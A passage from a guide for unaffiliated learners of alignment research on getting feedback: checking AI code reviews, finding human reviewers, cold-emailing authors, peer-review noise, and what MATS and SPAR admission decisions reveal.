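| The learning rate is too high | Tries a tenth of it | No difference |

If she had accepted the second claim and "fixed" the labels, she would have created a bug that wasn't there before.

She can test how well the model reviews her own code by planting bugs in it, as Bianchi and colleagues did with their papers. She takes ten working scripts, puts one realistic bug in each, and mixes them with ten other working scripts that she leaves unchanged. If the model catches six of the ten bugs, its true recall could be from about 26% to 88%, but she will know whether it misses bugs and how often it objects to correct code.

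Better feedback doesn't always lead to better work. In a writing experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people added about 15 words to their drafts after feedback from an objective AI and 7 after feedback from a mildly flattering one, but the researchers found no detectable difference in the quality of the final texts. These were everyday writing tasks, not research where a bug could change the conclusion. Still, the result fits what happened to the agents, who got accurate criticism and didn't do much with it.

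### What she loses by delegating the checking

Someone upskilling wants to learn to notice bugs herself as well as get a finished result, so it matters who finds them. Kruger and Dunning's argument applies here, because judging a review takes much the same skill as doing the work. Someone who has never found a padding bug herself will have trouble telling the 12 real flags in Dong's example from the 16 false ones.

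Help from AI can also make people overconfident. Samsonau cites a controlled study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. But *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, suggests that users may have lost confidence in their own ability after repeatedly seeing the model produce polished text faster than they could. Those who relied heavily on it to edit their text were in effect giving up control over what to change.

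She can avoid much of this by reviewing each script herself first. She spends twenty minutes looking for bugs and writes down what she finds and how sure she is that nothing serious remains. Then she asks the model to review the script and checks each bug it reports. If she missed a real bug, she finds out the same day and learns what to look for next time. On her own, she might have taken two months to find it, or never found it. This shortens one of her slower feedback loops, but it won't reveal bugs that both she and the model missed.

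The choice of project matters as well. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, a physicist who supervised Claude through a research calculation says he starts graduate students on well-defined problems, often follow-ups to earlier studies, where they can make mistakes safely and he can easily see where they have gone wrong. He gave Claude a problem at about that level. A learner who hands an agent an open question takes on the supervisor's job without his knowledge of the subject. If she gives it a replication instead, she can at least check its result against the published figure.

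## Which people will review the work of someone without an affiliation?

AI models are better at finding faults in code than at judging whether a conclusion follows or whether an idea is worth three months of work. A learner still needs people to judge those things, and she has to find them among strangers who have little reason to help her.

### What feedback from people changes

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large online retailer. Colleagues, usually two, had to review an engineer's code before it could be added to the company's main codebase. Some teams sat in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes apart. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments per program than those on split teams. When the pandemic sent everyone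 home, the gap shrank to 0.57 comments. The researchers estimate that sitting near teammates increased comments by 18.3%.

About half of this effect came from follow-up exchanges, because engineers who sat near their teammates asked more questions about the comments they got. New and young engineers benefited most.

The company later told its engineers to come back to the office three days a week. Those whose teammates came back too became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those with teammates elsewhere, a large change given that only 3.5% of programs had such bugs. But the data on comments and on bugs come from different years, so the study doesn't directly show that the comments prevented the bugs. Everyone in the study also already had reviewers, so it didn't measure the effect of going from no reviewer to one, which might matter much more than getting an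 extra comment or two.

In 1996, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 comparisons between people who got feedback on a task and people who didn't. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of the comparisons it made performance worse. They argued that feedback helps less when it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. A learner has some control over where feedback directs her attention, because she chooses what to ask. She is more likely to get comments on her work, rather than on herself, if she asks "Which of my claims doesn't follow?" instead of "Am I good enough for this field?"

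The evidence on pair programming, in which two people write code together at one screen, is also mixed. Erik Arisholm and colleagues (2007) had 295 professional programmers make the same changes to a program, either alone or in pairs. Overall, pairs were neither faster nor more often correct, and their combined working time was 84% higher. But on the more complex of two programs, pairs produced 48% more correct solutions, and most of that gain came from junior programmers. So two beginners may benefit from pairing on difficult code, but they would waste time pairing on everything.

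### Why reviewers are scarce

Reviewing takes time from the people who are best at it. At the retailer, the reviewer had been at the company longer than the author in 70% of reviews, and experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. The company accepts this because it gets better engineers in return, but an alignment researcher who spends an evening on a stranger's code gets nothing comparable. Transformer describes reviewing as hard and unpaid even for conferences, where researchers have to do it.

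AI has made the shortage worse by making papers much faster to write but not much faster to read carefully. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, ran a text detector on the 969 position papers (papers that argue for a view) submitted to it in 2026. It reports that 273 of them (28.2%) appeared to contain AI-written text throughout.

A long, polished draft used to show that the author had put in work, but it no longer does. Readers now look for other signs of effort, such as a result they can reproduce or a question that only someone who had run the experiment would ask.

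### Where she can ask

The waits in this table are rough estimates, since hardly anyone has measured them:

| Whom she asks | What they see | Usual wait | What they are good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of a forum | The write-up | Days, or no answer | Flaws in the argument, earlier work |
| Members of a research chat group | A question, a plot or a few lines of code | Minutes to days, or no answer | Problems with a tool or method |
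| The author of a paper | One question | Days, or no answer | Details the paper left out |
| A career adviser | Her plans | Weeks | What to try next and whom to talk to |
| Judges of a weekend research sprint | A short report, sometimes code | Weeks | An outside opinion on a small project |
| A reading group or local hub | Whatever she brings | Until the next meeting | Ideas, and questions back and forth |
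| Workshop reviewers | A finished paper | One to three months | Missing baselines, unclear claims |
| Another learner | Everything, including the code | Days | Bugs, and steps she forgot to explain |

Very few of these people will read her code. Most will see only an idea or a write-up, so they can't find a silent bug unless it produces a result they know is wrong.

Chat groups are the quickest place to ask. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a volunteer group on the chat service Discord, holds much of its research discussion there in public, including a channel on interpretability. In September 2025, Neel Nanda recommended a Discord server and a Slack group devoted to interpretability. A learner can paste in a plot and ask whether it looks normal. If nobody answers, the right person may just not have been online, so she can reasonably ask again a few days later with a clearer example.

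In a research sprint, small teams work on a problem over a weekend and submit a short report. Apart Research, a nonprofit, has organized many of these on AI safety, and judges with experience in the field score the reports and comment on them. The deadline limits how long a beginner can spend on a bad idea, but it also leaves little time for controls. A good score therefore shows that the judges found the project promising, but doesn't establish that its result is true.

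Career advisers usually look at a person's plans rather than her research. They can't tell her whether her probe works, but they may introduce her to someone who can. Local hubs in cities such as London and San Francisco, and student groups at universities, can do the same. Meeting in person might also help by prompting more follow-up questions, as sitting together did at the retailer, though a weekly reading group offers much less contact than a shared office.

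The forums and conferences were clearly active in 2026. Chat groups, sprints and local groups come and go more quickly, so a list from last year may already be out of date. Before planning around a group or sprint, a researcher should check that it has messages or an upcoming event in the current month.

### Posting on a forum

Many alignment researchers discuss their work on LessWrong, a public forum. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people only once existing members trust them. According to Transformer, working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in, and the suggested way is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. So a beginner starts on LessWrong, where anyone can submit a post, although moderators check a new user's first one before it appears.

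LessWrong doesn't allow first-time writers to use any AI-written text. Since early 2026, tighter rules have required established users to put AI text in labeled blocks, including text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. The site also automatically rejects posts that score above a certain level on an AI-text detector. Code, light edits, and facts or arguments found with an AI's help don't count as AI text.

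The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author believes. LessWrong gives the example of someone who is asked why she is so confident about a claim and has to admit that she didn't write that sentence and isn't that confident. Nanda objected that he dictates drafts and has a model tidy them before he edits the result, so he might have to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that those posts were fine, but they don't trust most people to judge this about their own writing.

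In July, moderators of the EA Forum (2026), where people also discuss AI safety, introduced a different rule, under which the site automatically labels posts according to an AI detector's score. They made the change because, when asked to disclose their use of AI, some authors disclosed too much and others too little.

These rules allow a learner to have a model criticize her draft, as long as she writes the sentences herself. That division of labor is sensible anyway, because she needs to be able to answer a commenter who asks, for example, why she chose layer 12.

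She may get no comments. One independent researcher has warned newcomers that good new ideas don't automatically attract interest on the forum, and that they shouldn't tie their self-worth to getting it. Silence is hard to interpret because readers may have found the post wrong, unclear or reasonable, or never opened it.

### Writing to an author

For emails to strangers, there is at least one researcher's own estimate. Eugene Vinitsky, who works on machine learning, got replies to about 10% of his early ones and about 25% once he was better established. He thinks that people who don't reply simply forget the message, so sending one costs almost nothing. (He also points out that people with names like his get more replies than others do.)

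If 10% of messages get a reply, a learner who writes to one person will probably hear nothing. If she writes to ten people, her chance of at least one reply is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and she would need to write to 22 to raise it to 90%. This assumes every message is as good as the first, which gets harder as she writes more of them, because a good message is specific to its reader.

A researcher without an affiliation can improve her odds of getting a review by choosing whom to write to. Nanda advises against starting with the best-known people in the field, and suggests writing to a paper's first author instead of the senior researcher listed last. The first author usually ran the experiments, gets fewer emails, and is more likely to remember which settings mattered. Nanda tells people who ask him for mentorship to apply to his MATS stream.

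In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda said there is a decent chance he will answer an email if he can do it within a minute, but that he has a high bar for anything longer. A request to "look over my project" could take an hour or a month, and the recipient can't tell which without opening the project.

Here are two messages about the same project, both to the first author of the paper that the learner replicated:

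| | Weak request | Strong request |
|---|---|---|
| Who she is | I'm passionate about AI safety and hoping to move into the field. | I'm a web developer learning interpretability. I replicated your truth probe and got 91%, against your 92%. |
| The problem | I've been working on an exciting project about how language models represent truth. | On 300 statements that I wrote myself, the same probe gets only 62%. |
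| Her doubt | | I can't tell whether my statements are too different from yours or my code is wrong. |
| What she attaches | My 28-page draft and all my code | One page with the plot and ten of my statements, and a script that runs in two minutes |
| What she asks | I'd love any feedback! Would you be open to mentoring me? | Did your probe also do much worse on new kinds of sentences? |

The author can answer the strong request from memory. If the answer is "Yes, ours did too. Try training on a second dataset", the learner has saved perhaps two weeks. If it is "No, we got about 85%", she knows to go back to her code.

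She also tells the author where to look by stating her doubt. Otherwise, a helpful reader might spend his one minute correcting the introduction. He probably won't run the script, but preparing it helps her, because she has to reduce the problem to a few lines and may find the bug while doing so.

Nanda and Jemima (2025), in *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, recommend a similar structure: a sentence or two of background, some evidence of the sender's ability, what she wants help with, why this person can help, and a concrete question. They wrote it for people attending Effective Altruism Global, a series of conferences where approaching strangers is normal. The evidence doesn't have to be a degree or a job; in one sample message, a student mentions a paper he replicated in his spare time, including the results that didn't work. They say this effort isn't necessary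 when writing to less busy people.

The strong request is limited because a question that takes a minute to answer gets a minute's worth of feedback. The author hasn't checked her code or asked whether the project is worth doing, so it would be a mistake for her to tell people afterwards that he has reviewed the project.

### Swapping work with another learner

A researcher without an affiliation is most likely to get her code read by someone at her own level who also needs a reviewer. Each can spend an hour or two on the other's project. They might meet through an online course, a chat group or a sprint.

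Peers can be useful reviewers. The students in Lee, Szegda and colleagues' study raised many problems that the AI agents missed, although instructors had checked the students' reviews. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that two people tend to notice different things, so a second reader will mostly add new criticisms.

But a beginner may miss the same mistakes she does. In Kruger and Dunning's study, the weakest students were worse than the strongest at grading other people's tests. A peer who also hasn't heard of the length problem could easily approve her probe.

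She can lower this risk by giving the other person a task that depends less on expertise, such as reproducing her result from the write-up without seeing her code. If he gets 78% instead of her 91%, one of them has made a mistake or she has left out a step, and they can compare their programs until they find the cause. This takes him a day or so instead of an hour, so she should ask only when she plans to publish the result, and she should reproduce his results in return.

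### How much a review can tell her

Someone without an affiliation can submit a paper to a conference or, more easily, to one of its workshops. Nanda thinks people generally overestimate how good a workshop paper has to be. Getting reviews this way requires only the time it takes to write the paper, and the reviewers don't know the researcher. But the decision to accept or reject the paper is less informative than it looks.

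In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew that the other existed. Their decisions were:

| Decision | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If each had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. On average, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Rejections were more consistent, partly because both committees rejected most papers. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time.

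NeurIPS had run the same kind of experiment in 2014 with 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on 25.9%. The conference received more than five times as many submissions in 2021, but its decisions were about equally noisy.

Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. When the organizers asked the researchers in charge of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof or very similar earlier work. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the noise, because some authors replied in detail only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper.

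Other studies also find that reviewers often disagree. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another large conference, by simulating second committees. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation for 2021 matched the disagreement measured at NeurIPS. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and finds that two reviewers preferred the same one of two papers 61.0% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

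So a single acceptance or rejection tells a learner little about her paper, but the comments can still be very useful. If a reviewer writes that she didn't compare her probe with a text-only classifier, she can check whether that is true, even if the reviewer's score was unreliable. In a survey described in NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, about half of the authors said the first reviews had changed how they saw their own paper, and the share was similar for accepted and rejected papers. More than 30% of authors thought better of their paper after reading the reviews.

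An unaffiliated researcher who submits to a conference can't be sure that a person wrote the reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis that classified 21% of the reviews at one ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated. She may wait two months for a review that she could have gotten from an AI model herself in two minutes.

### When reviewers can see who wrote it

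Reputation also affects reviews, which puts people without one at a disadvantage. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took papers that journals had already published, gave them invented authors and institutions, and sent them back to the same journals. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognized the papers. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

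Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, so random variation in reviews could explain some of those rejections. In a better-controlled experiment at the data-mining conference WSDM in 2017, reviewers who could see the authors' names favored famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who saw the same papers without names.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), a study of 447 Microsoft engineers, found a similar bias in code review. The author's seniority biased the engineers' reviews, but being told that the author had used AI did not.

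An unaffiliated learner is better off with venues that hide authors' names from reviewers, as many machine learning conferences and workshops do. On a forum she can't hide that she is new, but she can become better known by leaving useful comments on other people's posts for a few weeks before she publishes her own. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told the publication Transformer that it's much easier to take someone he already knows than a random person from the internet, whom he has to vet.

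### Are the field's own venues too closed?

Altair's remark is part of a larger complaint. Transformer argues that alignment researchers have built a small world with its own forums, funders and training programs, where many people live, work and socialize together, and that this makes it easy to mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of that field. Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Another group compared research on scheming AI systems with studies from 50 years ago of language in apes, in which researchers who hoped for a certain result read too much into what they saw. The group also noted that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the papers on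 scheming.

Researchers who prefer the forums mostly cite their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, now the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Transformer also says that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. The NeurIPS experiments also make it harder to argue that formal review is a reliable alternative.

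But unreliable reviewers can still be useful if they don't share the author's assumptions. Forum readers may quickly see how a probe relates to deception but be slow to notice that linguists published a better control for it years ago. One of those linguists might catch that, whether she sits on an unreliable committee or just gets an email from the learner. The learner can also use both kinds of venue, by posting a draft on LessWrong this week and sending a revised version to a workshop later, if the workshop's rules allow it.

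David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked alignment researchers outside universities why they don't publish in traditional venues. They tend to say they don't know how to write machine learning papers, are too busy, or already work with everyone they want to talk to. The last reason is fair for someone at a well-connected organization, but it doesn't apply to a solo learner.

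## What does acceptance or rejection by a program tell an applicant?

A solo learner can also get experienced researchers to look at her work by applying to a mentored program. Some learners apply every few months, partly to find out where they stand. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, so someone who misses one can soon try again. One fellowship has published a calculator for deciding whether to apply, which counts the information in a rejection as a benefit. But most applicants are rejected, often without a reason, and they can learn less from a rejection than they might think.

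### What an application involves

MATS (2026) estimates that its general form takes one to two hours. Applicants who pass this stage provide references and, depending on the mentors they choose, take coding tests, do work tests (short samples of the job) or have interviews. SPAR, an unpaid online program, has a general form and separate questions for each project, and interested mentors then arrange interviews. yeedrag recorded the hours spent applying to seven programs for 2025 and 2026, including nine on SPAR and 22 on MATS.

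The times below come from yeedrag and another recent applicant:

| Part of the application | Time | What she has if they reject her |
|---|---|---|
| General form | 1 to 4 hours | Answers she can reuse for other programs |
| Coding test | 1.5 to 2 hours | Often a score |
| Test of research judgment | 1.5 hours | Practice, but perhaps no score |
| Essays for particular mentors | 13 to 25 hours at MATS | A research proposal she can carry out herself |
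| Work test or research exercise | 3 to 7 hours | A small piece of finished work |
| Interview | Half an hour to an hour, plus preparation | A researcher's questions about her ideas |

An applicant probably learns most from the essays and research exercises, because she has to choose a question, design an experiment and say what each result would mean. When applying to Astra, a fellowship run by the research center Constellation, yeedrag had five hours to form hypotheses on a given topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation, which is much like a short practice project. yeedrag's favorite application was to ERA, another fellowship, because its interview questions required more careful thought about AI safety.

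Applicants learn less from other parts of an application. The coding test for LASR, a program in London, had multiple-choice questions on older machine learning methods, and yeedrag guessed many of the answers.

Three applications a year at 22 hours each take 66 hours, or about eight working days. A learner could spend that time on two or three practice projects and get feedback from the results. So applying is an inefficient way to learn where she stands, unless she also wants the place or plans to use the proposal she writes.

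### How many people get in

MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for summer 2026, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. In summer 2022, it accepted 33%.

SPAR accepts a larger share of applicants. According to its *Advice for applying*, the acceptance rate for fall 2025 was 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. yeedrag puts the overall rate for that cohort at about 18%.

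SPAR has probably become harder to get into since then. Kairos, which runs it, wrote on the EA Forum in September 2026 that the latest round had drawn 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and that it expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, the acceptance rate would be a little over 8%. Kairos thought many of the extra applications were weaker, but that the number of strong ones had also grown. A learner could therefore improve for six months and still face worse odds.

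### What MATS's records show

MATS (2026) is a collection of 31 statistical analyses of the program's admissions, dated May 10, with no named author. Whoever produced it had the application records. An AI agent probably did much of the work, since the notes mention an instruction file of the kind that Anthropic's coding agent reads.

Its tables are a better guide than its written conclusions, which don't always match them. In one place, the text gives applicants in the top tenth a roughly 60–70% chance of getting onto a mentor's list, but in the table beside it, only 97 of the 338 people in the top fifth got onto one. Even if all 97 were in the top tenth, the top tenth's rate would be below 58%.

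Applicants to MATS choose among "streams", each run by a mentor or a group of mentors. Summer 2026 was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally before the streams saw them:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview, a work test or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
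| Got onto at least one stream's list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

(The count for the third row is uncertain, because another analysis in the collection finds 1,059 people who applied to streams.)

An applicant learns almost nothing from passing the first screening, because nine out of ten people passed. A language model then graded the applications. On the empirical track, which covers experimental research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if a person's experience was far from the work in the chosen streams. A good researcher from a distant field such as physics could therefore get a low score.

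MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests how well this early score predicted the streams' choices. It uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person on a stream's list had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't on one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The AUC was 0.82 for everyone on the empirical track, but this is partly circular because MATS used the score to decide who reached the streams. Among those who reached them, it was 0.68.

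A low score was a strong sign that a person wouldn't get in, since only 22 of the 1,010 people in the bottom three fifths made it onto a list. But most people in the top fifth (71%) didn't make it onto one either.

Mentors also saw promise in some applicants whom the score would have excluded. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants who advanced by a special route for strong coding results. Five of them got onto a list, compared with none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally. Another 14 applicants failed at the scoring stage but were trainees in Neel Nanda's separate selection process. Eight of them got onto a list, mostly through that process. These groups are tiny, but a rejection based on the score would have been a poor guide to what mentors thought of these people.

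### Does admission predict good research?

MATS can check whether it chose well by looking at how mentors later rated the people it admitted. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* does this for three earlier cohorts. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings. The models would probably predict a new cohort less well, because they were fitted to these same people, with fewer than 70 in each cohort.

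The coding test predicted mentors' ratings even less well. In the same three cohorts, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in (an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78), but the scores of those admitted had almost no relation to their mentors' later ratings. MATS's analysis therefore recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

Coding may still be useful in research. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so it can't tell how well the weak coders it rejected would have done. Someone with a weak coding score usually gets in only if the rest of her application is strong, so the weaker coders who got in may have had other strengths that made up for it.

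Like applicants' early scores, a test of research judgment somewhat predicted mentors' choices. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that, of the people who took the test for summer 2026, 47% of those in the top grade got onto a stream's list, compared with 12% of those in the bottom grade. But people's test results were nearly unrelated to their early scores (a correlation of 0.03), so an applicant who does badly on one measure shouldn't assume she would do badly on the other.

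### People who apply again

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares 567 people who had applied to an earlier cohort with 1,633 who hadn't:

| | Had applied before | First application |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants: got onto a list | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Reached the streams on the empirical track: got onto a list | 25.9% | 14.6% |

In the second row, returning applicants were still almost twice as likely to get onto a list, and the gap in percentage points was wider than in the first row. By then, the two groups had nearly the same average early score (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors apparently valued something about the returning applicants that the score didn't measure. These results don't support the analysis's conclusion that returning applicants mainly do better at the early stages and that streams don't see the two groups very differently.

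People who apply again are a selected group, so their acceptance rate doesn't show that reapplying more than doubles a person's chances. Those who came close last time have more reason to return, and those who have learned nothing since may not bother. Returning applicants also know what is on the form. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they had got, so nobody can separate these explanations from real improvement.

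### Eight rejections and an offer

One person applied to nine MATS streams for the autumn 2026 cohort. Eight rejected the application, and the ninth, OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship had already rejected the same person. The applicant had research experience in mathematics and automated planning but no machine learning experience on their résumé, and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test.

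The weak test score and the missing experience had not prevented an offer. But someone with the same record who had not applied to that one stream would have received only rejections, and might naturally have blamed them on the score or the lack of experience.

yeedrag's record is just as uneven. MATS and Astra used the same references and the same coding score, a perfect 600. MATS made no offer, while Astra did. So did ERA, which yeedrag believes accepts about 1% of applicants, but MARS, a mostly online program, said no in the second round.

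Limited places explain some of this. MATS waitlisted 63 of the 189 people on its streams' lists, although at least one stream had been interested in each of them. As *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* points out about admissions in general, whether an applicant gets a place depends on who else applied that season, so the same application could succeed in one season and fail in another.

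A mentor also chooses someone for a particular project. Interpretability streams at MATS put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI control (ways of keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to) put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. At SPAR, the most popular project in fall 2025 got 249 applications and the least popular got five. SPAR mentors can also take nobody if they see no good fit, so the best of five applicants can still be rejected.

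Different people judge her each time, too. SPAR's mentors change from round to round, and each uses their own criteria. Conference reviewers often disagree about finished papers, and mentors reading an application have much less information.

If so much depends on fit and luck, applying to more mentors should help, and at both programs people who applied more widely did get in more often. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams got onto a list, compared with 18.7% for three to five streams, 17.5% for six to ten and 29.5% for 16 to 20. The analysis attributes most of the difference to stronger applicants applying more widely. But in its statistical model, the number of streams had a larger weight than the early score (0.28 against 0.19), so applying to more streams may itself help somewhat.

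Extra applications also take time away from the good ones. The autumn applicant wrote about 4,500 words for the nine streams, regretted applying to so many, and recommends three to five. About 1,000 of those words went to a stream the applicant wasn't very excited about.

### What one decision should change

Suppose that 30% of applicants are ready for a program, and that it accepts 40% of the ready ones and 8% of the others. Out of 1,000 applicants:

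| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not ready | 56 | 644 | 700 |
| Total | 176 | 824 | 1,000 |

The program accepts 176 of its 1,000 applicants (17.6%), roughly SPAR's rate in fall 2025. Of those it accepts, 120 are ready, as are 180 of the 824 it rejects. If a learner knew nothing else about herself, a rejection should therefore lower her estimate that she is ready from 30% to about 22%, and an acceptance should raise it to about 68%.

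A rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance because the program rejects most people, whether or not they are ready. Each rejection multiplies her odds of being ready by 0.65 (0.60 ÷ 0.92), while an acceptance multiplies them by 5 (0.40 ÷ 0.08), so it would take about four independent rejections to cancel out one acceptance.

A rejection can mean even less when the acceptance rate is lower. Suppose a program accepts 15% of the ready applicants and 1.7% of the others, for an overall rate of 5.7%, like that of MATS. A rejection then lowers her estimate that she is ready only from 30% to 27%. An applicant who feels crushed by a rejection from the most competitive program in the field has usually learned less than she would have from a rejection by an easier one.

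Three rejections from programs like the first would lower her estimate from 30% to about 11%, but only if they were independent. They aren't independent when she sends the same résumé and proposal each time, because if her résumé doesn't show what she can do, all three programs may miss it.

The difference can be large. Suppose that half of the ready applicants have records that show they're ready, and the program accepts 72% of them. The other half have records that look just like those of people who aren't ready, so it accepts 8% of them. The average for ready applicants is still 40%, and one rejection still lowers her estimated chance of being ready to 22%. But three rejections on the same record now lower it only to 18%, and it stays above 17% no matter how many more she gets. She already knows that her record probably looks weak, and another rejection based on the same record doesn't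 show whether her skills are weak too.

She would learn more from applying again if she did new work first. SPAR suggests that technical applicants complete ARENA's tutorials and do independent research, starting with replications. She can also learn something about her ability from a replication, even if nobody accepts her. If she has done nothing new since the last round, a second application mostly tests whether different mentors like the same material. Because mentors differ so much, that may still be worth a few hours if she can reuse her answers.

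She can also learn from how far she got. At MATS, fewer than a quarter of applicants got an interview, a work test or similar interest from a stream. If a stream interviews her and then rejects her, she could reasonably think she is more likely to be ready than she thought before applying.

The percentages in these examples are made up, and nobody can replace them with real ones yet. A program would have to admit some applicants it wanted to reject, and see how they did, to know how often it rejects people who are ready. "Ready" is also vague, since someone could be ready for one mentor's project but not another's.

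### Should programs give reasons?

Many rejection letters contain little that an applicant can use. Someone who had received several collected letters from more than 20 AI safety organizations and published an analysis in 2026, arguing that programs should say more. Almost all encouraged people to apply again. Nearly half recommended courses from BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken them.

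The analysis distinguishes near misses, people who need more skills, people who applied to the wrong kind of program, and people who are unlikely to succeed even with more training. A learner would do something different in each case. A near miss should apply again soon, someone who needs more skills should spend several months on them first, and someone who chose the wrong kind of program should look for a different kind. But many programs send all of these people the same rejection letter.

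SPAR's advice page says that a rejection isn't a judgment on an applicant's potential, and that the gap between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. It also says that a rejection sometimes does mean the applicant needs more skills. Both statements are true of applicants as a group, but because the page is written for everyone, a rejected applicant can't tell from it which applies to her.

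Giving each rejected applicant individual reasons takes a lot of time. If MATS had spent ten minutes on each of the 2,077 people who didn't get an offer for summer 2026, that would have taken about 346 hours, or almost nine full-time weeks for one person. In a discussion of the letters, a commenter with experience of large recruitment rounds also pointed out that in some countries a rejected candidate could use a stated reason as evidence of discrimination.

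The reasons mentors give for a rejection might not be very accurate, either. A mentor who chose between two good applicants may remember only that one had more research experience, although a different mentor would have chosen the other. If the mentor tells the rejected applicant to get more research experience, she may spend six months on it without improving her chances with the next mentor, who wants better software engineering.

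As a compromise, the same commenter suggested that programs could send general advice to people who leave early and individual feedback to those who reach the last rounds. If MATS spent the ten minutes only on the 393 people who got interest from a stream but no offer, the total time would fall to about 66 hours. MATS already does something like this. One person who reached the third round got long, personal comments on a work test, though a language model had written much of them. A learner who gets such comments should check them as she would any other AI review.

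Some programs have found less laborious ways to tell applicants more. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, uses seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for near misses and for overqualified applicants. SPAR has a separate letter for the top 10% of rejected applicants. A program could also tell everyone what the strong answers had in common, so that applicants can compare their own. This takes the same amount of work however many people apply.

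Elsewhere on the EA Forum, an applicant asked for one sentence giving the main reason for a rejection, "even if it's hurtful." Without one, people have to guess, and someone who works alone has no colleague to tell her that the program had 20 applicants for every place. She may give up because she thinks experts assessed her ability and found it lacking, when a language model had only given her application a low score for relevance.

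Sometimes a rejection is a mistake. SPAR first told yeedrag that they had been rejected from every project. The two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then wrote to ask whether they had got in, and were surprised to learn of the rejection. There had been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked. After yeedrag contacted Kairos, SPAR offered them a place.

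## Do accountability partners, study groups and public progress logs help?

A mentored program gives a learner a mentor, weekly meetings, an end date, and other people who notice when she falls behind. If every program rejects her, she can still arrange most of this herself by agreeing to report to a partner every Friday, joining a study group, posting her progress in public, or staking money on finishing.

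These arrangements are meant to help in different ways. A researcher can't quietly move a deadline that someone else knows about. If she writes down what she finished each week, three nearly identical entries in a row will show her that she is stuck. If quitting would mean losing $100 or having an awkward conversation, she may keep going through a bad week. And some people find it easier to start working when somebody else is working too.

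Most of the evidence comes from people who were trying to lose weight, exercise, quit smoking or finish a course. They usually knew what they had to do and found it hard to keep doing it. Someone learning alignment research alone has that problem too, but may also be working hard on the wrong thing.

### Reporting progress

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016) combined 138 experiments with a total of 19,951 people. Each experiment randomly assigned people either to a program that got them to monitor their progress, for example by weighing themselves or counting their steps, or to a control group. On average, the programs improved people's results by 0.40 standard deviations. This means a random person from the program does better than a random person from the control group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the program had no effect.

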